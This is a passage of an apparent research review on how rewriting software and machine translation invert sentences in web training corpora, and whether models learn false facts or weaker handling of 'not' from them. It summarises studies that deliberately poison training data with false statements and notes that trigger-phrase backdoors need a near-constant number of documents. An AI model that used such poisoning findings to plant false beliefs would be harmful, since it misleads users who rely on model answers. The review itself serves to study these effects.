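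The same calculation works for websites that use language models, but it takes more guesswork because only the share of pages with AI text, 24%, has been measured. If a tenth of those pages paraphrase an existing article, they make up 2.4% of all pages. If they are also of average length, pass filtering at the same rate as other pages and have 0.1% of their sentences inverted, the inverted sentences make up 0.0024% of the corpus. This is about a sixth of the first estimate, 0.014%. To match that estimate, the models would have to invert nearly 0.6% of their sentences.

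### Why the average misleads

An inversion rate of one sentence in 7,000 may be harmless for well-covered subjects, but it can matter more for subjects with few sources. If a rewriter reverses a statement about whether smoking causes cancer, the corpus still has thousands of pages with the correct version. A planning dispute in a small town may have only one newspaper report and two rewrites of it. If one rewrite reverses the outcome, a third of the corpus's pages on the dispute are wrong, even though the corpus-wide inversion rate hardly changes.

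Machine-written text also seems to be most common where there are fewest other sources. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the highest-ranked group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% of pages in the lowest-ranked group. The lowest-ranked group consists mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, which may be the only sources on many local subjects.

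The same problem is larger in small languages. Suppose half of the text in a language is machine-translated and translation inverts 1.4% of the sentences. Then 0.7% of the language's sentences are inverted, which is fifty times the average in the worked example. Both numbers are assumptions, but the first fits what Thompson and colleagues found in the smaller languages. The language may contribute so little text that the corpus-wide error rate is unchanged to several decimal places. Its speakers may also have few independently written pages on a medical or legal question, since the translated pages often derive from a single English article.

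Errors from spinning are concentrated in certain topics. The most common topical words in the spun wiki pages that Zhang and colleagues collected included "business", "insurance", "car" and "weight". A reversed sentence is therefore more likely to concern insurance or weight loss than medieval history. Some of the affected advice could affect a reader's finances or health.

Spinning can also repeat the same inversion many times. One campaign in the wiki data put 716 pages on 228 sites. If the source contained a word with three listed synonyms, one of which inverts the sentence, and the program chose at random among the synonyms and the original, about 179 of those pages would make the same false claim. Near-duplicate removal would leave many of them in place. The other 537 or so would keep the right meaning at that point, so correct copies would outnumber inverted ones by three to one. If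 the program always replaced the original word, the ratio would fall to two to one.

Corpus builders change the share of inverted sentences again when they decide how often to use each source. Thompson and colleagues note that builders usually repeat high-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia, several times in training. This lowers the overall share that a model sees, but it only helps with subjects that those sources cover, which probably don't include the town's planning dispute.

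## Testing whether models learn false beliefs from inverted text

An inverted sentence in a corpus does harm only if training on it changes a model's answers. Nobody appears to have tested this with accidental inversions from paraphrasing software. Researchers have instead planted false statements on purpose, which lets them control how many true and false versions a model sees. Their results are only indirect evidence about accidental inversions.

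### Belief as a preference between two statements

"Belief" is shorthand here for something a researcher can measure. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, define it as a model's preference between a true and a false answer to the same question:

log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question)

A positive number means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Each question also appears in ten forms, such as a direct question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and a true-or-false statement, because a model may repeat a sentence from its training text and still answer a reworded question differently.

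Neither measure is enough by itself. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a Llama model on false capital cities. It named the false capital in 6 of 12 replies when they asked for the city, and in 11 of 12 when they asked for a sentence. In 10 of those 17 false replies, the model gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one, so a test that only compared probabilities would have missed them.

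Negation complicates the test because "The drug did not reduce deaths" has more tokens than "The drug reduced deaths", and longer sentences tend to get less probability regardless of meaning. A fair test would compare two models, one trained on a corpus with the flips and one on the same corpus without them. Length affects both models about equally, so its effect largely cancels out.

### Why training tends to copy frequencies

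Suppose a corpus contains the opening "The regulator said the drug" many times, followed *a* times by the true ending and *b* times by the flipped one. If a model gives the true ending probability p and the flipped ending 1 − p, its total training loss on these sentences is

−*a* log p − *b* log(1 − p)

The loss is smallest when p = *a* / (*a* + *b*). With 98 true endings and 2 flipped ones, the best value of p is 0.98. A model that gave the flipped ending zero probability would have an infinite loss, so training favors leaving some probability on a false sentence that recurs in the data.

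That result describes an ideal model with no other information. A real model may see a sentence too few times to learn it, use clues from the rest of the page, or have learned related facts that make one ending more plausible. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether models favor true statements more than their frequency alone would predict.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

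The most careful experiment on this question is Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He generated 5,000 mathematics problems and put each into the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then trained small models from scratch on two versions of the corpus:

- **Random errors.** Each wrong solution contains its own plausible slip, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15.
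- **One false rule.** Every wrong solution to a given type of problem makes the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

Krestnikov added the probability a model gave the correct solution to the probabilities of all the wrong solutions his error generator could have produced, which averaged 12 per problem. He measured the model's preference as the correct solution's share of that total. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduces these frequencies scores 50%.

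| Model size (parameters) | Random errors, all possible wrong solutions counted | Random errors, only the wrong solution in the corpus counted | One false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model assigns the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the wrong solutions contain random errors, a modest advantage. When the wrong solutions follow one false rule, the correct solution has no advantage at any model size. Its share is slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions are a little shorter. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

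Small models assign some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training, so the smaller models' low scores against random errors don't show a preference for falsehood. In a related arithmetic test with no errors in the corpus, the smallest model gave the correct solution a probability of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which exaggerates the preference for truth. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the rest equally among 12 wrong ones. It has no preference between right and wrong overall, but each wrong solution gets only about 4%, so the correct one is more probable in every pairwise comparison. In Krestnikov's largest model, the correct solution had the higher average score per token in 87.4% of pairs. He tested the explanation by raising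 the number of false rules from one to two. The share of pairs in which the correct solution scored higher rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, while its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

The contrast between random errors and a consistent rule also appeared in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, which are still small. On problems they had not seen in training, the correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a single rule. The one exception was a rule that added a fixed error to the first multiplication and left the other steps correct. Against that rule, the correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has not tested an explanation for this.

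The frequency of false solutions had a much larger effect. With a single false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the text, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%. A single rule produces only one wrong solution per problem, so variation among wrong solutions can't distort these figures.

Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and false copies in which each name was always replaced with the same wrong name, such as "France" with "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of both preferred the true version of a new paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. A spinner that replaced names this consistently would produce similar text.

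### Where a negation flip fits

The rest of this paragraph is inference, because none of these conditions exactly matches a negation flip. Random errors are spread across many wrong answers, so each one gets little probability. A negation flip of "The drug did not reduce deaths" can produce only one false claim, so if half the copies of that sentence lost their "not", they would all support that claim. Attribution flips can produce different false claims, since one program may credit the statement to the manufacturer and another to a minister. Polarity flips vary in wording, but "raised deaths" and "increased deaths" make the same false claim.

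Accidental flips don't follow one rule across topics, so a model has to memorise each one separately. Learning a flipped sentence about a drug doesn't teach it to flip a sentence about a tax. By contrast, a model that has learned to expand a(b + c) as ab + c can make the same mistake on a problem it has never seen. Round-trip translation comes closest to following a rule, because it drops negations far more often than it adds them.

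Other pages may also keep a model from learning the flipped claim. If the drug did not reduce deaths, there may be articles about the share price falling and doctors choosing another treatment, which fit badly with the claim that it did. Krestnikov has some evidence for this. When he added steps that checked answers through other kinds of problem, the smallest model's preference for the correct solution rose from 47.2% to 70.9% of pairs. He measured this only with the pairwise method, so the true effect could be smaller.

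The quality of the writing may also matter. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models trained on conflicting statements favoured the more formal and better-written ones. A clumsy spun page would therefore influence a model less than its source would, but this would not protect against a fluent rewrite by a language model.

### Raising the share of false text

Churina and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, that had already learned 52 well-known facts. They continued pretraining the models on text about those facts, written in the style of news, forums, encyclopedias and other sources. In 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text, a plausible false answer replaced the true one. For example, hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

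With 10% false text, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. With 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and with 90% or more, they gave it more than 55% of the time at every model size. Another 25% to 35% of replies typically matched neither answer. That share changed little as the false text increased, so the additional false answers mainly replaced true ones.

These results are close to what the models would produce if they copied the frequencies of true and false answers in the training text. If 30% of replies match neither answer and the rest follow those frequencies, false answers should make up 7% of replies at the 10% level, 35% at the 50% level and 63% at the 90% level. The measured rate at 50% is a little lower, perhaps because the models retained something from their original training. This comparison is rough, and Churina and colleagues don't make it.

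Prior knowledge protected the models less than one might expect. Concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted more than specialised ones. Preferences also tended to flip suddenly after long periods without change, so a check early in training could miss a later flip. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, correct answers had also become rarer, but more of the replies were unclear rather than false.

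### From a wrong answer to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a false belief affects how a model uses a fact. They trained eight models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each chosen country. Matched control models got the same number of extra true statements. In direct comparisons, the models ranked the false capital above the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

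They then used the models in a guessing game with eight cities on the board. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is in a given group of four, and a fixed rule converts the answers into a choice of city. The game ended on the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. But accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the result can be a third city. Counting only repetitions of the planted falsehood would therefore understate the damage.

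A model could also answer the direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. After training on 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true city to the false one. The model's average preference for the true capital in those cases had fallen almost to zero.

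This study also provides a check on the frequency argument, because the training data for the smaller Qwen models included 465 true statements per country alongside the false ones. With 100 false statements per country, or 18% of the total, the smallest model's average preference for the false capital was 17.4%. With 1,000, or 68% of the total, it was 61.3%. These results are in the range that the argument predicts, although the close agreement is partly luck, since the model already knew the capitals and the score averages over tokens.

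The second half of the study tests a falsehood that more closely resembles a rewriting error. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, police reported that 183 people faced legal action and that 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. Afterward, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

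They then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described the people as arrested for arson produced the arrest claim in 58.3% of answers. Passages that gave the wrong number but described the people as charged never produced it. A spinner that replaces one legal verb with another could have the same effect as the arrest wording. Only 7 of the 15 false answers in the first test repeated the number 183, so a search for the original wording would have missed most of them.

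### Concentrated falsehood and scattered accidents

These experiments used far more false text than accidents are likely to produce. When Tian and Rizoiu trained the smaller Qwen models with 1,000 false statements per country, false documents made up 35% of the tokens, while inverted sentences were 0.014% of the total in the corpus-level worked example. The planted statements also repeated a few claims hundreds of times near the end of a model's training. Accidental flips mostly affect different facts and are spread through the whole corpus.

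The frequency argument depends, though, on how often the true and false versions of the same fact occur, not on their share of the whole corpus. Tian and Rizoiu note that some attacks that teach a model to misbehave after a trigger phrase need a nearly constant number of documents, even when the corpus grows. This can be consistent with the frequency argument because the trigger phrase hardly occurs elsewhere, so almost all the text that follows it comes from the attacker. A fact that appears on only a few pages is similarly vulnerable, even in a huge corpus.

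Large amounts of true text on other subjects may not correct a false belief. Tian and Rizoiu took three of their models that had been trained on false capitals and trained them further on text that left out the affected countries. Replies that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct statements, however, restored the right answers. A corpus would contain many such statements for a well-known fact, but may have none left for an obscure one.

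Correction did not fully undo the effects of the false statements. In one experiment, these had entirely replaced the true statements before the correction. The corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but they picked the right card in only 10.8% of games. Control models that had never seen the false statements picked the right card in 88.4% of games after the same extra training. The gap between corrected and control models was much smaller when true statements had stayed beside the false ones, which is more likely with accidental flips.

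### A nonsense term learned by accident

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a documented case of a model learning from accidentally corrupted text. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* traces it to a likely source, a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" is in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that read straight across the page would have joined them. The phrase later appeared in nearly two dozen papers. One publisher corrected it to "scanning electron microscopy", while Elsevier defended it as shorthand for electron microscopy of vegetative structures.

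Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found the same column error in two papers from the 1950s. They also found a second probable cause in Farsi, where the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot, so a translation error could have put the phrase into Iranian papers independently.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the nonsense term by giving several models passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the term, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

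The case shows that an accident affecting very few documents can leave a lasting trace in models. It also fits the frequency argument. "Scanning electron microscopy" is far more common, but the corrupted text may have been the only continuation of those old papers' particular wording in the models' training data. However, completing a passage is a narrow test, and it doesn't establish that the models would describe vegetative electron microscopy as a real technique if asked. People also noticed the phrase because it is gibberish, and they might not have noticed a lost "not".

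### Rewritten text that improved truthfulness

The best evidence against serious harm comes from ReWire, which prompts a 70-billion-parameter model to improve web pages. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the 10% of rewrites that a quality classifier scored highest and mixed them with an equal amount of good web text. They then compared models trained on this mixture with models trained on the web text alone.

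| Test | 3 billion parameters, web text only | 3 billion, with rewrites | 7 billion parameters, web text only | 7 billion, with rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, one correct option (MC1) | 0.185 | 0.213 | 0.234 | 0.266 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct options (MC2) | 0.324 | 0.355 | 0.361 | 0.406 |
| World knowledge | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.513 | 0.543 |

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. With so few questions, a gain of three points on MC1 could be chance, but the rewrites did better in all six comparisons. If inversions in the rewritten text lowered scores on these tests, something else raised them by more.

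Other factors could explain the result. The rewriting model could have added facts from its own training, and the mixture contained twice as much distinct text, so the models saw each document half as often. Nguyen and colleagues did not count inversions, but they acknowledge that rewriting can introduce hallucinations and suggest filtering the rewrites for factual accuracy. The tests also mostly cover popular subjects, where correct sentences would outnumber a few inverted ones.

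One of their printed examples suggests that a strong rewriter can even repair errors. The source page is an argument for surgery without blood transfusions, in the stilted wording of a spun article. It describes emergency operations as "tricky to perform using blood administration concepts". The original author presumably wrote "blood management", which means limiting blood loss, but "blood administration" could mean giving a transfusion. The rewritten page correctly explains that emergency operations may be unsuitable for bloodless surgery. The rest of the source page made the right meaning clear. A rewriter would have no such context for a flipped claim about an unfamiliar event, and might only make the false version more fluent.

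### Two worked cases

The frequency argument leads to very different results for common and rare facts. The first and last rows of the table are invented, and the middle row is the hypothetical spinning campaign in which a quarter of 716 copies carry the same inversion. The last column assumes that the model copies frequencies and has no other information.

| Fact | Correct copies | Flipped copies | Probability of the correct version |
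|---|---|---|---|
| Stated 1,000 times, 2% flipped | 980 | 20 | 98% |
| Spinning campaign | 537 | 179 | 75% |
| Stated three times, two flipped | 1 | 2 | 33% |

In the first case, a model that always writes the likeliest version gets the fact right. If it samples versions according to their probability, it writes the flipped one in about 2% of answers. Related facts elsewhere in the corpus would probably lower that share further. Tian and Rizoiu saw a similar gap between probability and answers when they spread 999 false statements over 11 countries. The models never named a false capital in 55 replies, but the probability of the first token of the false answer rose to about 13%.

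The last case could be the small-town planning dispute, if both rewrites of the newspaper report reversed the outcome. The false version would then be the most likely one. How often this happens depends on where the rewriters get their text. If two sites rewrite the report independently and each has a 2% chance of reversing the outcome, both will reverse it one time in 2,500. If the second site rewrites the first site's page and preserves its errors, the chance is about one in 50.

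Three copies may also be too few for the model to memorise anything about the dispute. It would then answer based on how planning disputes usually end, and would be right only if this one ended the usual way.

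## Testing whether inverted text weakens a model's grip on negation

A model can get facts right and still mishandle "not". For example, it may correctly report that a drug failed to reduce deaths, but list the patients who took the drug when asked which ones did not. More true statements about the drug's effect wouldn't fix that error, so negation needs its own tests. A tester puts the relevant facts in the prompt, or uses facts the model already reports correctly, and checks whether adding "not" changes the answer as it should.

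Nobody appears to have pretrained models on text with different amounts of corrupted negation and compared how well they handle negation. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from benchmarks, small training experiments and translation data.

### How a lost "not" could do harm

A language model learns what "not" means from the text that tends to surround it. In the invented sentence "The drug did not reduce deaths, so the hospital stopped buying it", a model that keeps track of the "not" will predict the second half better than one that ignores it. If a rewriter drops the "not" and leaves the rest alone, the hospital stops buying a drug that reduced deaths. Many such sentences would make "not" less useful for predicting what comes next.

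A flipped sentence standing alone carries no such signal. "The drug reduced deaths" is ordinary English with no surrounding text to contradict it, so a model may learn a false claim from it but learns nothing wrong about "not". The exception is a sentence that contradicts a great deal of other text, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", which could teach a model to discount the "not".

Dropped and added negations also do different amounts of damage. Suppose 15 of every 100 sentences contain a negation and a program deletes it from three of them. The 12 that remain are still correct, so the text that follows "not" is as reliable as before. The three errors join the 85 affirmative sentences and make up 3.4% of that group. If the program instead added a false "not" to three affirmative sentences, three of the 18 negated sentences, or 16.7%, would be wrong.

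| Errors, as a share of the original negated sentences | Wrong affirmative sentences, if "not" was deleted | Wrong negated sentences, if "not" was added |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 16.7% |

Translation systems delete negations far more often than they add them, so most of their errors end up among affirmative sentences, where correct text dilutes them most. Deletions should affect how a model writes more than how it reads. If a fifth of the negations are missing, a model that continues "The hospital stopped buying the drug because it did" will have seen "not" a fifth less often in such places, and may omit it more often itself. This reasoning assumes that the model simply copies frequencies, and no one has measured the effect on either reading or writing.

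### How current models do on negation tests

Early language models handled negation poorly. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) found that BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that the next generation of models, GPT-3 and its relatives, were often insensitive to negation, and that larger models did no better or even worse, unless their developers had fine-tuned them to follow instructions.

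Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether a statement was faithful to a given text or to known facts. GPT-4o inserted one "not" into each statement, which made true statements false and false ones true. 1,950 statements remained after automatic checks and manual review.

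On the 1,200 statements from the largest source, half of them faithful, inserting "not" made the models more likely to call a statement a hallucination, whether or not it was faithful. Their counts of correct answers imply that they accepted 56% of the faithful statements without the "not" and 14% with it, and rejected 68% of the unfaithful statements without it and 82% with it. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 74% to 51%, about what guessing would give, and was still 51% when it was asked to reason step by step.

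Part of that drop may come from the test itself. "It is not Berlin" is a true but unhelpful answer to "What is the capital of France?", and a model might reject it because it is unhelpful.

Barreto and Jana (2025) found in *This is not a Disimprovement* that prompts that warned the model or gave it a persona raised overall accuracy by up to 3.17% and accuracy on what they call distractor negation by up to 25.14%. Within a family of models, accuracy depended more on a model's attention to negation words than on its size.

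Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) present the newest large benchmark in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing benchmarks, which gave 105,048 pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid correctly answers the second question. They counted only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly.

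| Model | Repeated its original answer after the negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

When a model changed its answer, the new answer was usually of the right type, such as another city. Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, and when it was also their most common reply to negated questions. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 34.2% of cases where the original answer matched its most common reply, and in 53.2% of cases where it didn't.

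The strongest models do much better on other tests. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) told models which reading of negation to use, because the right one depends on the setting. If a railway timetable lists no night train, there is none, but a medical record that mentions no allergy may be incomplete. They generated small logic problems, used solvers to work out the answers under four readings, and put the problems into plain English. Two frontier models scored 100% on the main set. The best open model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the reading. All the open models changed their answers on more than half of the problems when the same rules came in a different order.

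Retrieval systems have more trouble with inverted text than the models that write answers. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited documents so that each supported the opposite of an original claim, then checked whether retrieval systems scored the two versions differently. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, two neural retrievers ranked the original higher in 58% and 56% of pairs, close to chance. BM25, an older method that matches words, did so in 84%. A model that handles negation perfectly could therefore still base its answer on an inverted document.

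### Why models still get "not" wrong

Corrupted training data is only one possible cause of these errors. Negation may instead be too rare in training text, the training objective may not reward learning it, or the questions may be flawed.

An experiment by Kassner and Schütze helps to separate these causes. They trained BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with as many negative sentences as positive ones. The corpus had 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, and subjects in the same group shared the same properties. Every sentence was true, so if a subject was good, the corpus could contain both "x is good" and "x is not bad". For 30% of the subjects, they held out either the positive or the negative sentences for testing.

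BERT correctly completed 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only 20% of the new ones. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every test sentence correctly. Negation was neither rare nor corrupted in this corpus, so BERT's failure must have had another cause, most likely its training objective of filling in blanks. However, classifying a sentence may be easier than completing one, and BERT is a small, old model.

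Other work on objectives supports this reading. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) added an objective that penalises a model for giving high probability to unlikely completions of negated sentences, and BERT's error rate on a test of negated facts fell to 4%. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to shift its preference further when it was more confident in the original answer. On new questions of the kind used in training, the model changed its answer 97% of the time, up from 58%. On the five other sources, the rate rose from 47% to 85%, and the model's average score on four general tests hardly changed.

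Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that fine-tuning a model on documents that flag a claim as false can make it believe the claim. If pretraining works the same way, which is an assumption, a correct denial and a copy that has lost its "not" might teach a model much the same thing. Losing the "not" would then add less harm than expected, because the correct denial would already do some harm.

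The rarity of negation probably contributes as well. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, examined eight popular datasets for training and testing language understanding. The datasets contained fewer negations than general English, and a model could often ignore those negations and still answer correctly. Tan and Blanco improved several models' scores by continuing their pretraining on text with negations. Continuing it on the same amount of affirmative text made the models substantially worse, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

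Results also depend on how the question is phrased. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports very different accuracy for the same content depending on whether the negation is a prefix or the word "not". Few people would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model might assume the "not" is a mistake and answer the ordinary question. The repetition rates found by Yoon and colleagues may therefore overstate how often models misread "not" in normal text.

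Corrupted data looks like the weakest of the four explanations. If 1% of a corpus has been through a round-trip translation that damages 9.3% of negations, fewer than one in a thousand of the corpus's negated sentences would be wrong as a result. That seems too few to produce error rates of 37% to 71%.

The models also seem to have learned the word "not", despite their errors. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), six base models reacted to a negation more than 95% of the time but were much less accurate on negated prompts than on affirmative ones. Yoon and colleagues traced the same weakness to particular parts of Gemma 3 12B. One part that helps to retrieve the original answer normally gives 36% of its attention to words such as "Spain". That share fell to 9% when the model handled a negation correctly, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. The "not" still had an effect in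 the failures, but it was too weak to change the answer. Noisy training text could in principle explain the weak effect, but no study of these models has varied the training text to find out.

### What noisy negation data has done so far

The closest data on mismatched negation comes from translation. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* found, by a rough count, that 17.4% of the Chinese-English training pairs had a negation word on only one side, nearly always the Chinese side.

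Many of these pairs are good translations. An English translator may write "unknown" for a Chinese phrase that means "not known", and "unknown" wasn't on the word list used for the count. Tang and colleagues suggested filtering out the mismatches, but they didn't retrain a system without them.

Their counts suggest that a system can tolerate a lot of mismatch. Of the Chinese sentences with a listed negation, 62% had an English partner without one, yet a system trained on these pairs dropped only 4.1% of negations when it translated from Chinese. It evidently learned more than word-to-word links, perhaps because most of the English partners expressed the negation some other way. A translation system is also trained on both sentences, so its data includes the evidence of a true mismatch, while a model pretrained on a rewritten web page gets only the rewrite.

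Rezaei and Blanco (2024), in *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, found that noisy paraphrases can help. They fine-tuned a model to answer questions about passages containing negation, and gave it an automatic paraphrase without negation, such as "vacant" for "completely uninhabited". In a sample of 100, only 64% of one program's paraphrases preserved the meaning, yet adding them raised accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. A second program's paraphrases preserved the meaning in 83% of cases and raised accuracy to 66.4%. However, the model always saw the original passage with the paraphrase, whereas a spun article in a corpus appears without its original.

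Deliberate reversals can be useful when the training task uses them. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes further pretraining on sentences with negations added or removed. Doing both worked better than doing either alone, and adding negations alone worked better than removing them alone. One of the tasks is to judge whether one sentence follows another, so a reversed sentence can serve as a labelled wrong answer, unlike an accidental flip, which has no label.

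### One internal direction for negation

Nguyen and colleagues also recorded their six models' activations during translation, which are the numbers a model computes at its layers. For each language, they used 150 pairs of short sentences that differed only in a negation. They subtracted the positive sentence's activations at one layer from the negative sentence's, then averaged the differences across pairs. This average is a direction in the space of activations.

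Adding a multiple of this direction while a model read a positive sentence often made the translation negative, and subtracting it often removed a negation. A direction taken from English alone also worked on Vietnamese, French and Chinese sources. Depending on the model and language, it added a negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed one in 77% to 99%. Directions calculated separately for each language were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Subtracting the direction also reversed 30 of the 44 translations from Chinese that had no separate negation word, for example changing "unwilling" to "want".

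Random directions of the same size rarely had these effects. Their median rate of adding a negation was zero for every model and language, and they removed a negation in at most 8% of cases. Nonspecific disturbance to a model can apparently make it drop a "not" but not add one, which matches the errors translation systems make.

These models presumably learned from web text with some inversions in it, and they still formed a clear internal signal for negation, so existing levels of noise don't prevent a model from learning one. Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the training data, so their experiment can't show whether cleaner text would have made the signal stronger. Because of the overlap between languages, good English text might support negation in a language with many poor translations, or errors in one language might weaken the signal in others.

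A clear signal also doesn't guarantee correct answers. In Gemma 3 12B, the English direction added a negation to 99% of English test sentences and removed one from 95%, yet the model repeated its original answer to more than half of the negated questions from Yoon and colleagues.

### An experiment with flipped pretraining text

Measuring the effect of corrupted negation directly would require training otherwise identical models on text with different numbers of flips. One workable design is as follows:

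1. **Text.** Take 30 billion tokens from FineWeb and find the sentences with "not", "n't", "no" or "never". Leave affixes such as "un-" alone, to test whether any damage spreads to them.
2. **Flips.** Remove the negation from 0, 1, 5 or 20% of these sentences, repair the grammar and leave the surrounding text as it is. Two people check 500 of the flips by hand.
3. **Control.** For each level above zero, make another corpus with equally many random word swaps. Each swap replaces one word in a negated sentence with another of the same part of speech and similar frequency, but leaves the negation alone.
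4. **Insertions.** Make one more corpus in which affirmative sentences gain as many false negations as the 20% corpus lost.
5. **Models.** Train models with 150 million, 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, on 20 tokens per parameter. Use five random seeds for the two smaller sizes and three for the largest. The seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the text.

This makes eight corpora and 104 training runs. The runs need about 8 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 5,400 hours, less than half the GPU time used to write FinePhrase.

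Models this small would answer many benchmark questions badly whatever text they were trained on, so the main tests should compare probabilities. A reading test could give the model "The Velm pump did not pass its safety test, so the hospital" and check whether "rejected" is more likely than "bought", then repeat this without the "not". A writing test would measure the probability of "not" after "The hospital rejected the Velm pump because it did". The invented name keeps the model from relying on facts it has learned. Both tests should also use "never" and negative affixes.

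Researchers could then fine-tune every model in the same way on CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions and answers about negated Wikipedia passages, and test the largest models on the questions from Yoon and colleagues. They could also extract the negation direction from each model and check whether flips in the training text weaken its effect. To check for general damage, they could measure each model's prediction error on unaltered text.

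The main comparison is between flips and word swaps at the same level. If both lower the scores equally, the cause is noise in general rather than corrupted negation. With five seeds per corpus and a standard deviation of one point between seeds, the experiment would detect a difference of two points about four times in five. With three seeds, the difference would have to be about three points to be detected as often.

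If models mainly copy frequencies, deletions should lower the writing score but hardly affect the reading score, even at the 20% level, and insertions should lower the reading score the most. The 1% level is about ten times the rate in the round-trip example, so if it clearly does no harm, accidental flips are unlikely to be causing negation errors in English. The 5% level is more relevant to smaller languages. If half of a language's text is machine-translated and translation damages 4% to 8% of negations, then 2% to 4% of its negated sentences are wrong.

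## Filters that see only the page

Corpus builders already run filters on every page, and these would be the easiest place to stop inverted sentences, but they don't have the text from which a page was rewritten. Without that text, a fluent inverted sentence looks like any other. "The drug reduced deaths" is normal English even if the original was "The drug did not reduce deaths." At best, a page-only filter can remove pages that a program has probably rewritten, along with any inversions they contain.

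### Language, length and layout rules

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes a typical sequence of filters. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. They removed sites on a blocklist and pages that were too short or long, had too many symbols or too much repetition, contained common spam phrases, or that a classifier didn't recognise as English. These rules and a few checks on individual sentences removed 84.6% of the documents.

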